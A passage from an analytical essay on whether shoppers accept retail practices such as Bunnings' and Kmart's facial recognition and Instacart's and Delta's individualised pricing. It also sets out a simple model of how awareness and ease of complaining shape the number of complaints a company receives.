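Safety was the most successful justification, but the Australian outcomes were decisions by a regulator and a tribunal, so they do not show what shoppers thought. The OAIC's 2023 survey is better evidence of public opinion. Most respondents were comfortable with the police identifying faces for public safety, but not with shops doing so to recommend products. The survey did not cover shops looking for violent customers, a use that falls somewhere between the two.

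A safety system also can't easily let people opt out. If Bunnings had offered an entrance without cameras, the banned customers would have used it. Shoppers therefore couldn't endorse the scanning by choosing it, as they can with a loyalty scheme. They could still support it as a rule for everyone, and surveys, public deliberation and elections are ways to find out whether they do.

Giving some customers discounts seems to provoke less anger than charging customers different prices, even when the amounts are the same. If two shoppers buy eggs priced at $4.79 and one has an 80-cent coupon, the difference in what they pay is the same as it was in Washington. Yet Instacart ended its price tests and kept its promotion tests. This fits the earlier surveys, in which most Australians called differential pricing unfair but most of Accenture's American respondents would have welcomed automatic discounts.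 A company could therefore avoid much of the protest by raising its standard prices and giving selected customers coupons, although customers without coupons would be no better off.

Efficiency is the hardest reason to assess because the company benefits first. Delta argues that faster analysis makes the market more competitive, which could help passengers, but passengers cannot see that benefit in the price of a single ticket the way they can see a coupon.

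### Protest and silence as evidence

The number of complaints about a practice depends on more than how many people dislike it. If a share $k$ of customers know about it, a share $o$ of those object, and a share $c$ of the objectors complain, then the share of all customers who complain is

$$k \times o \times c.$$

Suppose that 72% of customers object to a practice once they know about it, as in the Instacart survey, and that 2% of those who object complain. If only 5% of customers know, the company will receive about 7 complaints per 10,000 customers. If a news report then informs everyone, the company will receive 144, a twentyfold increase, even though customers who know are no more likely to object than before.

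The same 144 complaints could also come from a much smaller group of objectors. If a petition made complaining so easy that 10% of objectors did it, the company would receive 144 complaints when only about 14% of its customers objected. Campaigners can therefore make a minority view look like general opinion, much as secrecy can hide how many people would object.

The groups that exposed Instacart's tests helped organise the protest against the company, and most of the politicians who wrote letters were Democrats. Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025) describes a "massive backlash on social media", but the group has an interest in presenting its campaign as a success. The protest alone could reflect a vocal minority. The 72% in Consumer Reports' September survey suggests that the protesters' basic objection was widely shared,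 although most of those people may have felt much less strongly about it. Consumer Reports also campaigns on pricing, so a survey by an organisation without a position would strengthen the case.

The Australian evidence is less clear. Only 45% call facial recognition one of the biggest privacy risks, but the other 55% may also disapprove of it and simply worry more about fraud or data breaches. We can't tell from this result whether CHOICE spoke for most shoppers.

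In all these cases, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that people accepted the practice. Bunnings' customers mostly did not know about the scanning, and Instacart advertised that shoppers were unaware of its tests. Delta's passengers know that fares change, but cannot tell from a fare why it changed. Drivers may know exactly what an app pays them but have no other work to turn to. Some people will also have stayed quiet out of resignation, and others because they didn't mind.

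Customers' silence would be stronger evidence that they accept a practice if the company had clearly told them about it and they could easily have shopped elsewhere. Kmart stopped scanning shoppers in July 2022, the same year that CHOICE reported the practice, so few of them had to decide whether to return knowing that the cameras were on.
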